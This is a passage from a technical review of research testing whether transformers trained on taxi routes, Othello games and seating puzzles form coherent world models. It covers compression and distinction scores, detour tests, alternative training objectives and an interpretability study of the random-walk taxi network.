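- **Noisy shortest paths.** To imitate traffic, they added a random delay to every street, usually larger for longer streets, and found the shortest route again. They did this with 50 different sets of delays.
- **Random walks.** These ignore the taxi records. Each walk starts at a random intersection, has a random length of up to 100, and takes a random legal turn at every step.

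They trained a small and a large transformer on each set and kept whichever predicted unseen rides better:

| Training routes | Sequences | Tokens | Parameters in the chosen network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 120 million | 89.3 million |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Random walks | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion |

No pair of origin and destination appears in both the training and the test data, so a network can't succeed by repeating a memorised ride. When the three networks took their top-ranked turn at every step, between 96 and 99 percent of their rides were legal routes to the destination. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97 percent of the time.

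### Scores for the taxi networks

The state probe in this experiment is a linear classifier that predicts the taxi's current intersection from the network's last layer. The older checks and the new scores give very different pictures of the same networks:

| Training routes | Next-token test | State probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
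| None (untrained network) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The standard errors are at most 0.02, so the random choice of test routes cannot explain the low scores. A linear classifier can read the taxi's position from the random-walk network's activations 99 percent of the time, and the network separates different states almost perfectly. But for half the states, the network accepts some continuation after one route and rejects it after another route to the same state.

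The training data, rather than a faulty map, may explain the low distinction scores in the second and third rows. Taxis following shortest paths almost never turn away from their destination, so it is reasonable for a network trained only on such paths to give those turns a probability below 0.01. The test counts that as forbidding a legal turn. The test histories are also random walks, which look nothing like the rides these two networks were trained on. This explanation works less well for the random-walk network, which was trained on random legal turns and tested on histories of the same kind.

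The random-walk network also had 39 times as many training tokens as the shortest-path network and about 17 times as many parameters. More data and parameters alone probably don't explain its better scores. The network trained on noisy shortest paths was as large as the random-walk network, and it had 14 times as much data as the shortest-path network but scored about the same. The variety of the routes seems to matter more, though the random-walk network had almost three times as much data as the noisy-path network.

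Vafa and colleagues found that the shortest-path network's compression got worse as the number of two-way streets at the current intersection rose. More two-way streets mean more legal exits, which give the network more chances to allow a turn after one route to the intersection and forbid it after another.

### Redrawing the map

The scores don't show what a network's mistakes look like, so Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map that each network's rides implied. They chose 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination and had the network generate a ride for each. Their algorithm starts with all the real intersections and no streets, then traces the rides one by one:

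1. If the new map already has a street leaving the current intersection in the stated direction, follow it.
2. If it doesn't, but the real Manhattan has such a street, add the real one.
3. If neither has one, add a false street with that direction as its label. It may lead to any intersection within half a mile, and the algorithm picks the one from which it can follow the most of the remaining directions.
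4. Give up on the ride if a new street would bring the intersection above four exits, or if the ride ends somewhere other than its destination.

The algorithm favours the network, since it adds a false street only when a ride can't be fitted without one. Some sets of rides don't fit any map. For example, if two rides start at the same corner and each makes a single move east, but they end in different places, no map with only one eastward street at that corner can fit both.

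The map from the random-walk network contained many false streets. Some had impossible orientations, such as a street labelled "north-west" that heads east, and others could exist only as flyovers above the real streets.

A network with a perfect map that sometimes wrote down the wrong turn would also produce false streets. To check this, Vafa and colleagues took legal rides and changed a random direction in 20 percent of them, to match the share of the network's rides that were illegal. The map from these corrupted rides was much closer to the real one, so isolated random mistakes do not explain the network's errors. The comparison is inexact because it matches only the number of bad rides, and a bad ride from the network may contain several wrong turns.

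The drawing probably also exaggerates how bad the network's map is, because one early error can spoil the tracing of many later rides. The algorithm failed to fit 1,987 of the 6,400 rides, although only about 1,280 were illegal. So several hundred legal rides must have failed too, presumably because false streets from earlier rides had taken the place of real ones.

Choosing origins and destinations at random also made the rides harder, lowering the share of legal rides from above 95 percent to between 65 and 80 percent, depending on the network. Vafa and colleagues therefore redrew the maps from 50,000 rides whose origins and destinations followed the same pattern as the training data. More than 95 percent of these rides were legal, but the maps still contained false streets. They also did when the researchers allowed up to eight exits per intersection or false streets up to a mile long.

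### Detours

A driver who knows the map can recover from a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues tested this by interfering while a network generated a ride. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced its chosen turn with another. A random detour is a legal turn picked at random, and an adversarial detour is the legal turn that the network ranked lowest. They allowed only detours from which the taxi could still reach its destination in under 100 moves. The table gives the share of rides that were legal and reached the destination:

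| Training routes | Type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | Random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
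| Random walks | Adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

In the 1 percent column, the shortest-path network completed 66 to 69 percent of its rides, but most of those probably had no detour. Its training rides average about 38 turns, and if each turn has a 1 percent chance of a detour, about 68 percent of rides that long have none. A single detour was therefore probably enough to make most of the other rides fail. This is a rough estimate, because the standard error is about 5 percentage points.

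The random-walk network did best both on Vafa and colleagues' scores and on the detours, and they take this as evidence that the scores measure something useful. The evidence is limited, because there were only three networks and differences in their training could explain the same ranking. A random walk constantly leaves the best route, so the random-walk network's training included detours throughout, while the other two networks' training included almost none.

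A network can also navigate well despite a poor compression score. The random-walk network failed the compression test for half the states, but completed at least 99 percent of its rides when one turn in ten was a detour. Its weakness became obvious only when detours replaced most of its turns.

### Othello

For Othello, Vafa and colleagues used the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on championship games and the other on synthetic games of random legal moves. They took 1,000 samples for each test:

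| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True rules | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The synthetic-game network is the one clear success in the paper. It almost always allows the same continuations after two games that reach the same board, so ordinary next-token training can produce a network that passes the test. The championship network almost never allows the same continuations in that case, and its recall of 0.27 isn't far above an untrained network's 0.14.

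Li and colleagues' next-token test had already ranked the two networks in the same order as the new scores, since the championship network made many more errors on it than the other network did. The new scores made the difference much more obvious. Vafa and colleagues write that the older checks show the two networks "performing similarly", which is true in the sense that both usually choose legal moves.

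The detour results have the same pattern. In this version, another legal move replaces the network's chosen move, and the score is the share of games that stay legal to the end:

| Training games | Type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | Random | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Championship games | Adversarial | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
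| Synthetic games | Random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Synthetic games | Adversarial | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

An Othello game has up to 60 moves. With a 1 percent chance of a detour at each move, about 55 percent of full-length games have no detours. The championship network completed 66 to 70 percent of its games legally, so it recovered from some detours but failed in roughly two thirds to three quarters of the games that had at least one.

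The championship network's perfect score without detours is surprising, because its error rate in the next-token test was 5.17 percent per move. At that rate, only about 4 percent of 60-move games would have no illegal moves. The network probably did better here because it followed its own top choices, whereas Li and colleagues measured the error rate on other players' games. Othello games have no origin or destination to vary, so a network that always plays its top-ranked move from the opening position repeats the same game. If Vafa and colleagues started every game from that position, the perfect score is based on a single game.

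In both Othello and Manhattan navigation, networks trained on random moves did much better than those trained on purposeful ones. Random play reaches unusual positions and eventually includes every legal move. Expert games contain mostly good moves, so they give a network little evidence about whether a bad move is illegal or just rarely played.

### The seating puzzles

The third experiment tested large language models that had not received any special training for it. It used the puzzle with three people and three seats. Vafa and colleagues first checked whether the models could solve puzzles in which the statements leave only one possible arrangement. They then measured compression and distinction on puzzles that could leave several arrangements open:

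| Model | Accuracy on fully specified puzzles | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

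The paper gives inconsistent figures for the highest compression score. The main text states that no model exceeded 40 percent and an appendix gives the limit as 35 percent, but the results table lists 53 percent for the larger Qwen model. The table is probably right. Mixtral had the second-highest score, 35 percent, so the text may have been written before the larger Qwen model's result was available.

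GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. A model has to be consistent on all five statements to pass, so the score is lower than the rate of agreement on a single statement. If GPT-4's disagreements were independent, a pass rate of 0.21 would mean that it contradicted itself on about 27 percent of statements. The same calculation gives about 12 percent for the larger Qwen model. These rates are too high to dismiss as occasional slips.

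The compression scores are misleading on their own. GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on compression, but its distinction recall was 0.18, the lowest of all the models. A model that tends to give the same verdict whatever the input will score well on compression and badly on distinction, as the simplest model of the two-column game did. GPT-3.5's scores are consistent with this behaviour but don't prove it.

The two kinds of puzzle also require different reasoning. Solving a fully specified puzzle means finding the one arrangement that works, while judging a new statement when several arrangements remain means checking whether the statement fits at least one of them. A model may do worse on the second task because it does not distinguish what is possible from what is certain. That would be a failure of logic, but a different one from losing track of who sits where.

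All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones. The scores show that a model could solve these puzzles without treating equivalent situations the same way, but they don't indicate how well current models would do.

### Training a network to predict its own next state

Teoh and colleagues later used the taxi data to test whether a different training method would give better scores. They start from the fact that a transformer can look back at every earlier token when making a prediction. It therefore doesn't have to summarise a route as a current position, and next-token training does little to encourage this.

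Their method, next-latent prediction, adds that incentive. After each token, a transformer computes a vector called the hidden state, from which it calculates the probabilities of the next token. Let hₜ be the hidden state after t tokens. During training, the method adds the following steps:

1. A small three-layer network receives hₜ and the token that comes next, and predicts hₜ₊₁.
2. Training penalises the difference between this prediction and the hₜ₊₁ that the transformer actually computes.
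3. A second penalty applies if the predicted and actual hidden states lead to different probabilities for the following token.

The small network acts as the transition function δ in an automaton. For the taxi data, it predicts eight steps in a row, each time from its previous prediction and the true next token. After training, the transformer generates routes without the small network.

The transformer could make its hidden states easy to predict by making them all alike. Teoh and colleagues guard against this by treating the actual hidden state in step 2 as a fixed target, so that training moves the prediction towards the target and never the reverse. Ordinary next-token training, which continues alongside, also discourages identical hidden states because they would produce identical next-token predictions.

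Teoh and colleagues prove that if the next-token and hidden-state predictions are both perfect, hₜ is a *belief state*, meaning that it contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future. The proof works backwards from the end of a sequence. The last hidden state before the final token is enough to predict that token. If the hidden state at some step is enough to predict everything after it, then so is the one before, because it gives the probabilities of the next token and, together with that token, the next hidden state.

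The theorem does not guarantee that two routes to the same corner produce the same hidden state, because a hidden state that stored the whole history would also satisfy both conditions. If the two routes do produce the same state, there must be another reason, such as the limited size of the vector or the fact that simpler states are easier to predict.

Teoh and colleagues trained four transformers on the random-walk data. One used only next-token prediction, and another used next-latent prediction. A third used multi-token prediction, in which extra layers predict several future tokens separately. The fourth used joint multi-token prediction, which takes into account the tokens in between. All four scored 100 percent on the next-token test:

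| Training method | Compression | Legal rides | Legal rides with detours | Effective rank of hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.65 | 97.0% | 85% | 160.1 |
| Multi-token | 0.64 | 98.1% | 95% | 57.7 |
| Joint multi-token | 0.32 | 97.1% | 87% | 215.8 |
| Next-latent | 0.71 | 98.7% | 95% | 52.7 |

The detour column gives results for runs in which a random legal turn replaced the network's choice 75 percent of the time. The effective rank measures roughly how many independent directions the hidden states vary in. Teoh and colleagues expected a network with a compact map to use fewer directions. Next-latent prediction had the lowest rank and the highest compression score. They also redrew the map of the network trained this way, using Vafa and colleagues' algorithm, and found that the false streets were sparse and mostly local.

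Compact hidden states are not enough to make a network treat two routes to the same state alike. The multi-token network's effective rank is almost as low as the next-latent network's, but its compression score is no better than the next-token network's.

The same network also weakens the case for a link between compression and detours, because it handled detours as well as the next-latent network despite a lower compression score. The joint multi-token network had less than half the compression score of the next-token network but handled detours slightly better. However, Beckmann and colleagues later changed a taxi model in a way that raised both its compression score, from 0.524 to 0.691, and its success with detours, from 63.1 to 71.9 percent.

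It would be a mistake to compare the 0.71 with the 0.50 that Vafa and colleagues reported for random walks. Even the next-token network scored 0.65 in the new experiment, so next-latent prediction accounts for a gain of only 0.06. Teoh and colleagues do not give standard errors for these scores. Several other things changed between the two experiments:

- The networks have 88 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion. They have the same number of layers, 48, but each layer is much narrower.
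- Training went through the data six times instead of once, because Teoh and colleagues found that performance was still improving after one pass.
- The test used only origins and destinations at most 50 steps apart, where Vafa and colleagues had allowed up to 100.

Teoh and colleagues shortened the trips because random walks don't teach a network to plan an efficient route, so on a long trip even a network with a correct map might not reach its destination within 100 moves. Shortening the trips was reasonable, but it probably raised all four compression scores, since nearby destinations make the test easier. The results also don't include distinction scores, so they don't show whether any of the networks raised its compression score by confusing different places.

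### Predicting several turns ahead

Zhong and colleagues looked more closely at a version of multi-token prediction in which the hidden state predicts the next token as usual, and extra layers transform the same hidden state to predict the tokens two, three or more steps ahead. They argue that this pulls together the hidden states of histories that lead to the same future, which a network needs to compress those histories. Their mathematical argument relies on a linear approximation to training, so it indicates a tendency but doesn't guarantee that real transformers behave this way.

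The same effect can also create false connections. Zhong and colleagues show this with a small linear model of five places. The training data contain two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. When the model is trained to predict only the next place, it learns only the moves in the data. If it must also predict two places ahead, it learns that A leads to E in two steps. Since both C and D lead to E, training then strengthens the move from A to D as well as A to C, although no route goes from A to D.

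They found a similar effect in small transformers trained on maps with 100 places. On one random network of streets, the probability of a particular kind of illegal shortcut rose from 0.000027 with next-token prediction to 0.000104 when the model predicted four tokens ahead. The total probability of legal moves fell from 0.995 to 0.985. These changes are small for a single move, but one illegal move makes the whole route illegal.

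Their remedy, *latent semantic enhancement*, adds two penalties to multi-token training:

- The hidden state that the extra layers predict for a future step should be close to the one that the transformer computes when it has read the true tokens up to that step.
- It should also be close to the vector that the network uses to represent the token it is predicting.

The first penalty ties each prediction to the route that the taxi actually took, which discourages jumping straight to the outcome. The second keeps the hidden states from becoming too similar. When Zhong and colleagues left out the second penalty, the hidden states of different places moved much closer together. The extra layers are not needed after training, as in next-latent prediction. On the random street network, the two penalties reduced the probability of an illegal shortcut from 0.000104 to 0.000063 for predictions four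 tokens ahead.

They then trained networks on the shortest-path taxi data, with these results:

| Training method | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal rides with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.108 | 0.357 | 0.210 | 0.692 |
| Multi-token, 4 steps | 0.119 | 0.298 | 0.195 | 0.708 |
| Multi-token, 8 steps | 0.114 | 0.293 | 0.182 | 0.716 |
| Enhanced, 4 steps | 0.135 | 0.327 | 0.213 | 0.727 |
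| Enhanced, 8 steps | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.201 | 0.733 |

The best compression score rose by 0.035, about twice the standard error of the difference, but the same network's distinction precision fell by 0.072, about three and a half times the standard error. Zhong and colleagues write that their method preserves or even improves distinction precision, but this is true only in comparison with ordinary multi-token prediction, and clearly so only for four steps. Next-token training had the highest distinction precision of all. Some of the improvement in compression may have come from the network treating different places more alike.

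The four-step version was a better compromise. It kept distinction recall at the level of next-token training and lost less precision, but it improved compression by only 0.027. None of the five networks came close to passing the test.

Their setup is closer to the original than Teoh and colleagues' setup is. The transformer has the same shape as the small one that Vafa and colleagues used for shortest paths, and the next-token scores nearly match the original 0.10, 0.35 and 0.20. They trained for longer, with 30 passes through the data. In the detour test, each turn had only a 1 percent chance of being replaced, always with one different from the network's own choice. At that rate many rides have no detour, so the test can show only small differences between the networks.

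Their graded version of compression precision should give higher scores than the original all-or-nothing rule. But their next-token score is almost the same as the original one, and their standard errors are about as large as all-or-nothing results would produce, so their program may have used the original rule.

In next-latent prediction, the small network receives each token before it predicts the next hidden state. In latent semantic enhancement, the extra layers have to predict a hidden state several steps ahead without knowing the turns in between. This is feasible on shortest paths because the destination largely determines the route. On random walks, the coming turns are mostly unpredictable, so the extra layers could at best predict an average of many possible hidden states, and the gain in compression might disappear.

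## What a failed or passed test shows

Of the networks Vafa and colleagues tested, only the one trained on synthetic Othello games came close to passing. A low score can mean that a network tracks its world badly, but the score also depends on the acceptance threshold, the all-or-nothing scoring rule and the kind of sequences in the training data.

### The acceptance threshold

Vafa and colleagues repeated the taxi tests with four values of ε, and with the top-p and top-k rules in place of a threshold. The scores of the random-walk network changed a great deal:

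| Rule for allowing a token | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.10 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ε = 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ε = 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| ε = 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| top-p, p = 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| top-p, p = 0.99 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| top-p, p = 0.999 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| top-k, k = 1 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
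| top-k, k = 2 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| top-k, k = 4 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The standard errors reach 0.08, larger than in the main results, which explains why the second row gives 0.46 instead of 0.50.

With a threshold of one in a million, the network allows many illegal turns as well as the legal ones, so it behaves much like a model that allows everything, with near-perfect compression and very low recall. A threshold of 0.10 is high enough to exclude some legal turns. If a legal turn has a probability of 0.11 after one route and 0.09 after another, the network allows it only after the first, and the pair fails. Recall stays at 1.00 because illegal turns have probabilities far below 0.10.

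Vafa and colleagues reply that their conclusion is stable because no value of ε makes any of the networks coherent. They are right in the sense that no row of the table has a perfect score in every column. But between ε = 0.10 and ε = 0.0001, the failure rate on compression falls from 84 to 21 percent, while recall drops only from 1.00 to 0.97. The top-p rule with p = 0.999 also gives a much better compression score than the main result, without lowering the distinction scores. The network fails under every rule, but the well-known figure of one half depends on the choice of ε = 0.01.

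Lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 removed more than half of the compression failures. In many of those failures, the network probably assigned the failing token a probability between 0.0001 and 0.01 after the second route, so it had not ruled the token out completely. The scores don't show the token's probability after the first route. A fall from 0.3 to 0.005 would be a real contradiction, while a fall from 0.012 to 0.008 would mean very little. A tester could separate the two cases by recording both probabilities.

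The threshold matters less for the two networks trained on shortest paths. Under all ten rules, their distinction recall stayed at or below 0.34 and their distinction precision at or below 0.48, even when a very low threshold raised their compression to 0.70.

The top-k rows are the least informative. An intersection has 2.15 exits on average, so at most intersections the k = 4 rule counts some illegal turns as allowed. Even in a network with a nearly perfect map, the illegal turns ranked third and fourth can vary from route to route. With k = 1, only one turn counts as allowed, and a tiny difference in probability can decide which of two legal turns it is.

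### One disagreement in thirty continuations

A pair of histories fails the compression test if a single token in any of the 30 sampled continuations falls below the threshold after the second history. With about 50 tokens in each continuation, a pair has about 1,500 chances to fail. If each token fails independently with probability d, the pair passes with probability (1 − d)¹⁵⁰⁰, which is one half when d is about 0.046 percent. Under these assumptions, a network could score 0.50 even though about 99.95 percent of its tokens pass the check.

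The assumption that errors are independent does not fit the data well. If it held, tripling the number of continuations would cube the score. The shortest-path network scored 0.14 with 10 continuations, so it should have scored about 0.003 with 30, but it scored 0.10. Most pairs seem either to fail within the first few continuations or not to fail at all. This network's continuations may also be nearly identical, since a shortest path leaves few choices, and extra samples would then add little.

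The experiment in which Beckmann and colleagues moved the destination while keeping 60 pairs of routes fixed allows a similar check on the random-walk network. They recorded how often its continuations contained an illegal move. The fourth column below shows the score we would expect if every illegal move caused a disagreement and all of them were independent:

| Moves to the destination | Median length of continuation | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Expected score | Actual score |
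|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.983 |
| 5–11 | 43 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 1.000 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.933 |
| 21–30 | 72 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.817 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.05 | 0.700 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.00 | 0.400 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.00 | 0.167 |

For distant destinations, the actual scores are far higher than the expected ones, for two likely reasons. The illegal moves may be concentrated in certain pairs, leaving the others free of them. The network may also allow the same illegal move after both routes, in which case the pair passes despite the mistake.

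If the errors are concentrated in certain pairs, each of those pairs contains several disagreements, so the average disagreement rate is higher than 0.05 percent. In that case, the strict scoring rule overstates the problem less than the simple calculation suggests.

The table also helps separate the effect of length from the effect of distance. In the last three rows, the score falls from 0.700 to 0.167 and illegal moves become about eight times as common. The continuations in these rows have almost the same median length, so longer continuations can't explain the fall. The network makes more mistakes per move when the destination is far away.

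The strict rule follows from the definition of recovery and shows whether the match is perfect. A graded score is more informative about how often a network's outputs contradict each other.

### Legal moves and likely moves

Next-token training rewards a network for matching the probabilities in its data, not for allowing every legal move. This may explain the low distinction scores of the taxi networks trained on shortest paths. Balogh and Jelasity point out that networks trained on high-quality chess games likewise can't distinguish illegal moves from strategically bad ones.

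This objection doesn't explain the compression result for random walks. In that data, the best possible prediction depends only on the taxi's current intersection, its destination and the number of moves so far, and Vafa and colleagues always compared two routes of the same length. A perfect predictor would therefore give every token the same probability after both routes and pass at any threshold. It would give almost no probability to some legal turns, such as those that leave too few moves to reach the destination, but it would do so after both routes.

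The detour test doesn't use a threshold, so a network with a correct map could give poor turns a low probability and still recover after being forced to make one, by following a good route from the new corner. The two networks trained on shortest paths almost never recovered when one turn in ten was a detour. A preference for good turns can't explain this by itself, but the lack of detours in their training might.

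Balogh and Jelasity tried to remove the ambiguity during training. They trained some of their chess networks to spread their probability evenly over the legal moves instead of predicting the move a player had made, so the training target directly marked bad moves as legal. Their strongest adversary still won at least 99 percent of games against the three networks trained this way on random games alone. However, many of their networks suddenly became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the limit in the training data, so some of the adversary's wins probably reflect the length of the game more than errors about which moves are legal.

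### Inside the random-walk network

In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues published a detailed study of the random-walk taxi network that Vafa and colleagues had released. They argue that the network contains a highly faithful map of Manhattan and that it fails because it loses track of the taxi's position on that map.

The network has 48 layers, each of which computes a vector of 1,600 numbers for every token. For each intersection, Beckmann and colleagues averaged these vectors over many rides that passed through it, then subtracted the overall average to get a direction that represents the intersection. To read the taxi's position on a new ride, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the network's current vector. At layer 18, this method was right 99.7 percent of the time.

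They then tested whether the network uses these directions when it chooses a move:

1. Choose two intersections, X and T, that are each one move from the same destination but need different moves to reach it.
2. Give the network a ride that has just arrived at X.
3. At layer 11, subtract the direction for X from the network's vector and add the direction for T.
4. Check whether the network's top-ranked token is now the move that leads from T to the destination.

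The edit worked in 93 percent of 200 trials. Without it, the network never chose that move, and directions for random intersections worked only 8 percent of the time. This is direct evidence that the network uses its representation of position.

Beckmann and colleagues also tested whether the network represents the streets. The direction for an intersection was enough to recover its complete set of legal moves in 99.4 percent of cases. To test whether the network also represents where each street leads, they trained a linear probe for each compass direction to predict the next intersection. At intersections held back from training, these probes were right for 89.2 percent of legal moves.

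The network also represents the direction of the destination, and the researchers call this representation a goal compass. When they removed it, at least 99.5 percent of the network's moves were still legal, but its success rate in reaching destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94 to 23 percent. The network's ability to make legal moves is therefore partly separate from its ability to find the destination.

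The weakness comes from how the network stores intersections. It fits 4,516 directions into a small part of the available space, with 90 percent of their variation in 244 dimensions. The directions overlap, an arrangement researchers call superposition, so a strong signal for one intersection also produces weaker signals for others.

Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, so the overlap is not random. If the network confuses two of these intersections, a move that is legal at the wrong one is often legal at the right one too. This pattern also fits the earlier evidence that networks group states with the same legal next moves. Beckmann and colleagues see this grouping as a partial protection against errors, and it does not prevent the network from distinguishing the intersections within a group.

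### Why the continuations fail

The network's signal for its current position weakens when the destination is far away, and interference from other intersections grows as the ride gets longer. The combined effect is worst when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Only 0.1 percent of positions in ordinary rides meet both conditions. When Beckmann and colleagues had the network drive between the kinds of distant points that Vafa and colleagues used to redraw its map, the share rose to 5.4 percent, and these positions accounted for 57.4 percent of the rides that left the street map.

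Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal moves by what was happening inside the network just before each one:

- In 29 percent, the strongest signal was for an intersection with little resemblance to the true one.
- In 25 percent, it was for a wrong intersection with a direction similar to the true one.
- In 24 percent, the true intersection still had the strongest signal, but weaker signals for other intersections supported the illegal move.
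- In 16 percent, a separate signal that encourages the network to end the ride had become active far from the destination.

Most of the rest were unlucky draws, in which the network had given illegal moves a total probability below 0.001. In each of the four groups, removing the interference while keeping the true position signal reduced the probability of illegal moves by 63 to 90 percent.

The detour test showed the same pattern. A single forced turn did not noticeably weaken the position signal. Repeated forced turns took the taxi far from its destination on unlikely routes, where the signal was already weak.

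Of the 146 pairs of routes examined for the compression test, 94 failed. In all 146, the network's vectors at the end of both routes gave the correct shared intersection. The failing pairs tended to have more distant destinations, and about 28 percent of the sampled continuations left the street map. In the experiment that moved the destination, both routes again gave the correct intersection in 419 of 420 cases, even though most pairs with distant destinations failed. The position encoded in the network's vectors was therefore almost always correct when the continuation began, and the errors arose later.

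As a further check, Beckmann and colleagues helped the network track the taxi's location by adding the direction for its true intersection to the vector at layer 11 after every move. This raised the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691 and the share of rides between distant points that stayed on the street map from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

### The internal map and the behavioural definition

These results change what a compression failure means for this network. Vafa and colleagues describe it as a failure to recognise that two routes lead to the same state. But in the pairs that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the network represented the same intersection after both routes and usually made its mistake somewhere along the continuation. This fits the structure of a minimal distinguishing sequence, in which the disagreement is always about the last token, after a longer history than the one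 the tester started with.

The failures still count under the behavioural definition, because this network allows illegal turns in many of its continuations. The definition applies even if the network has a good map but loses track of its position on it. Either way, someone following the directions would be sent to a street that does not exist.

The two groups are partly answering different questions. Vafa and colleagues ask whether the network's outputs match the street map, and find that they do not always match. Beckmann and colleagues ask what the network has learned and which part of it goes wrong. Their answer is more useful for repairing the network, since it suggests training on more long rides with distant destinations instead of teaching it the streets again. But Vafa and colleagues also infer from bad routes that the network's internal map is incoherent. That inference goes beyond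 their own definition, and the new evidence counts against it.

The new evidence also has limits. The street probes were wrong for about one legal move in ten, so the evidence for accurate streets is weaker than the evidence for accurate intersections. The experiment that reinforced the position signal used the true location, which the network does not have during an ordinary ride. It also added the same signal after both routes, which could make the network's predictions more alike for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The improvement in legal rides makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Even with the added signal, about 31 percent of pairs failed.

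Some failures may come from the length of the test sequences. Training rides had at most 100 tokens, but the original code allows a history and its continuation to total 128, so the network was never trained on the last 28 positions. In the table's rows for the most distant destinations, a 12-move route plus a continuation of median length comes to nearly 100 tokens, so many continuations probably crossed the limit. A tester could check whether length caused failures by scoring only the first 100 tokens.

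Beckmann and colleagues conclude that compression is sensitive to the same position errors as their other tests. Across the seven distances in the table, the correlation between the compression score and the rate of illegal moves was −0.957. But the link is weaker when different networks are compared. They also tested the smaller random-walk networks that Teoh and colleagues had trained:

| Network and training method | Steps with the wrong position | Rides that stayed on the map | Success with detours | Compression |
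|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, next-token | 1.52% | 91.5% | 63.1% | 0.524 |
| Small, next-token | 0.56% | 96.7% | 77.5% | 0.523 |
| Small, next-latent | 0.24% | 97.3% | 78.5% | 0.556 |

The small next-token network made position errors about a third as often as the large one and navigated better, but had the same compression score, so something besides position errors must affect the score. The two small networks scored lower here than the 0.65 and 0.71 that Teoh and colleagues reported.

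The claim of a faithful map also holds only for networks trained on random walks. In the two shortest-path networks, the averaged directions gave the right position at least 90 percent of the time for only 12.7 and 17.1 percent of intersections, compared with 99.6 percent for the large random-walk network. A linear probe was 92.3 percent accurate on new rides for the first of these shortest-path networks. But when Beckmann and colleagues used the probe's directions to change the taxi's apparent position, the network made the expected move in only 20.5 percent of trials. The high probe score from the original experiment therefore overstated how much that network relied on the taxi's position. For the shortest-path networks, the internal evidence is consistent with the low behavioural scores.

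In Balogh and Jelasity's chess experiments, one adversary chose moves to make a probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible. When it led the network trained on 10 million random games into an illegal move, that move was legal on the probe's board only 14 percent of the time. In the other cases, the move was illegal on the probe's board too, so the right information was present when the output was wrong, as in the taxi network. But Balogh and Jelasity conclude that their networks mostly don't use that information, while the taxi network's response to edits shows that it does. A probe can give a correct reading whether or not the network uses the information, and only changing the activations can show which is the case.

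### What a pass leaves open

A high compression score is hard to interpret on its own, partly because the score can fall as a network improves. In the training run by Beckmann and colleagues, the score fell from 0.404 after 200 updates to 0.000 after 1,500. Over the same period, the share of intersections for which the network represented the correct set of legal moves rose from 2.5 to 87 percent.

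Good scores on both compression and distinction are much stronger evidence, but they still come from a sample. If 1,000 randomly chosen pairs all pass, we can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.3 percent of all pairs would fail. This bound applies only to pairs chosen the same way and to faults the sampled continuations would reveal.

The W-method also needs a known limit on the number of states to guarantee that a finite set of tests is enough, and no such limit is known for a trained network. The chess networks that became unreliable after 150 moves show that this is a practical problem, because testing them only on games of the usual length would not have revealed the failure.

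Some differences between states appear so far ahead in a sequence that the taxi test almost never checks them. Only about one in 4,580 randomly drawn pairs of states differs in destination alone, so a sample of 1,000 pairs has about a 20 percent chance of including at least one.

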